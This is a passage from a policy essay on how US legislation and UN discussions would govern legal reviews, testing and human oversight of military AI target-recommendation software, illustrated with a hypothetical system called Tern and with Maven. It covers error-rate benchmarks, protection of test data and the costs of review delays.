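| Senate bill, section 1647 | Probably, if the military uses it in targeting | Reviews, realistic tests and records |
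| House bill, section 1524 | Yes, expressly | A wider Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons |
| Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No, its error-rate condition covers only autonomous weapons | An error rate no higher than trained humans' |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Yes, expressly | Tests and legal review before deployment |

Section 1647 is the defense bill provision closest to the specimen review. According to Just Security, it would require an updated legal review and a design review that considers the risk to "nontargets". The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions and train staff to question their output. Arms Control Today reports that systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and that a central repository would track failures and near misses.

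But some of its wording fits weapons better than lists of names. For example, operators must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Tern does not use force, so a Pentagon lawyer might argue that this part does not apply to it. This wording helps define "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase that also appears in a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly. His office says in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* that his bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons.

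Section 1524 is clearer about its scope. The committee's text, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, covers systems for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means choosing a weapon for a target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change". The section would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on testing, auditing and human intervention. The Pentagon would decide most of the details, so if it wanted to move quickly, it could write a weak testing rule and still comply.

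Slotkin's bill contains the clearest benchmark. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the secretary of defense could waive the ban for up to a year at a time. To issue a waiver, according to the text Congress published, the secretary would have to certify that the system is no more likely to act against "commander intent" than trained humans doing the same work are to make mistakes, as measured by their "documented error rate".

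The word "documented" is valuable because it would require the Pentagon to measure how often its own people are wrong. If missing a tank counted as an error, the early version of Maven would have failed, since it recognized far fewer tanks than human analysts did. "Commander intent" is a weaker part of the test. If a commander intends to strike everyone above a certain score, killing a civilian with a high score may fit that intent. The Senate committee adopted Slotkin's ban without the waiver, which made the ban stricter but removed the condition on error rates.

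Gillibrand's bill would treat target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. The people responsible for decisions would have access, as far as technically feasible, to the information they need to understand a recommendation. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense, would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed testing and a legal review and had arranged for logging and monitoring, but the bill sets no maximum error rate.

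Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI, and that they barely address risks that arise before the decision to attack. The defense bills also encourage the military to use more AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Senate version would direct the Pentagon to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed". According to Arms Control Today, the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to apply a strict testing rule.

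The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill on June 10. A vote on July 14 to move toward debate on it failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

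Congress usually votes on a compromise text in December or January, so negotiators could still keep, weaken or drop any of these provisions. If they dropped them all, the previous year's act would remain. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that act includes a framework for assessing AI models.

### Discussions at the UN

UN discussions cover both military AI in general and autonomous weapons in particular. Human Rights Watch proposed common good practices on reviews for the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, but these exchanges do not create binding rules.

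Buchan reports that states are also considering a treaty on autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover Tern. If the treaty also covered recommendation software, Buchan believes the states bound by it would have to review their existing systems again.

Earlier UN proposals on reviews were voluntary. In 2020 France recommended that states exchange information about their procedures and define best practices together. Six states, including the United States, Britain and Australia, proposed good practices for autonomous weapons in 2022. States could adapt these ideas to recommendation software without a treaty, for example by agreeing on how to test whether it recognizes protected emblems. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that the ICRC set up a working group to develop training data and standards for this purpose.

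### Objections to fuller reviews

Many reviewers could not carry out the specimen review alone. They are often lawyers on small committees, and the people who understand the software best may work for the company selling it. Buchan accepts that reviewers may need help from private-sector experts. It makes sense for those experts to explain how a system works, but the supplier should not choose the test data or mark the results. A small state could share independent testers with its allies and still reach its own legal conclusion.

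Missing ground truth is a harder problem, because even with more statisticians, a reviewer could not establish whether each person on a list belongs to a secret organization. The reviewer can still report a range, as in Tern's case, and approve only uses that would be lawful at the worse end of it. If the range is too wide to support any lawful use, the reviewer should refuse approval.

The army also needs to protect the test footage and results. An enemy who obtained Tern's results would learn to move vehicles through the city at night. If the supplier obtained the footage, it could train the software to pass. The army can reduce both risks by keeping the footage and detailed results within a small group and replacing some of the footage for each test. It could still tell legislators that the tests took place and whether the system passed. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to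 send congressional committees a summary of the testing before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

Delay may lead to more deaths if the software is better than the staff it assists. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress should oversee AI in targeting, but that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities. Suppose analysts approve 50 targets a day, 8% of them mistaken, and software would reduce the error rate to 5%. Waiting 30 days for a review would then lead to 45 more mistaken targets. But if the software also increased the number of targets to 200 a day, daily mistakes would rise from four to ten, and the same delay would prevent 180 mistaken targets.

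How much a delay matters therefore depends on whether the army uses the software to check its targets better or to find more of them. Reviewers could quickly approve functions that only warn of civilians, such as the one that detected a shepherd in Maven's video, and take longer over functions that add people or objects to a target list. They could also grant temporary approval for a narrow use, such as identifying vehicles in open country, while testing continues.

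Some lawyers may prefer to rely on verification before each attack. The commander has newer information than the reviewer and can notice that families have moved into a building since the test. No general test of Maven's accuracy would have revealed what was inside the school in Minab on the day of the strike. Approval might even weaken verification, because officers may trust a system more if they know it has passed a review. The West Point cadets similarly deferred more to an adviser described as well tested.

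This is a good reason to protect the final check, but officers still need the review's findings to do that check well. An officer looking at one file cannot discover that Tern is wrong about a third of the vehicles it recommends in the city at night. The reviewer should tell officers about such weaknesses, because telling them only that Tern has passed could give them false confidence. Officers would then know which recommendations need the most checking, and the army would know how many analysts to have on duty.
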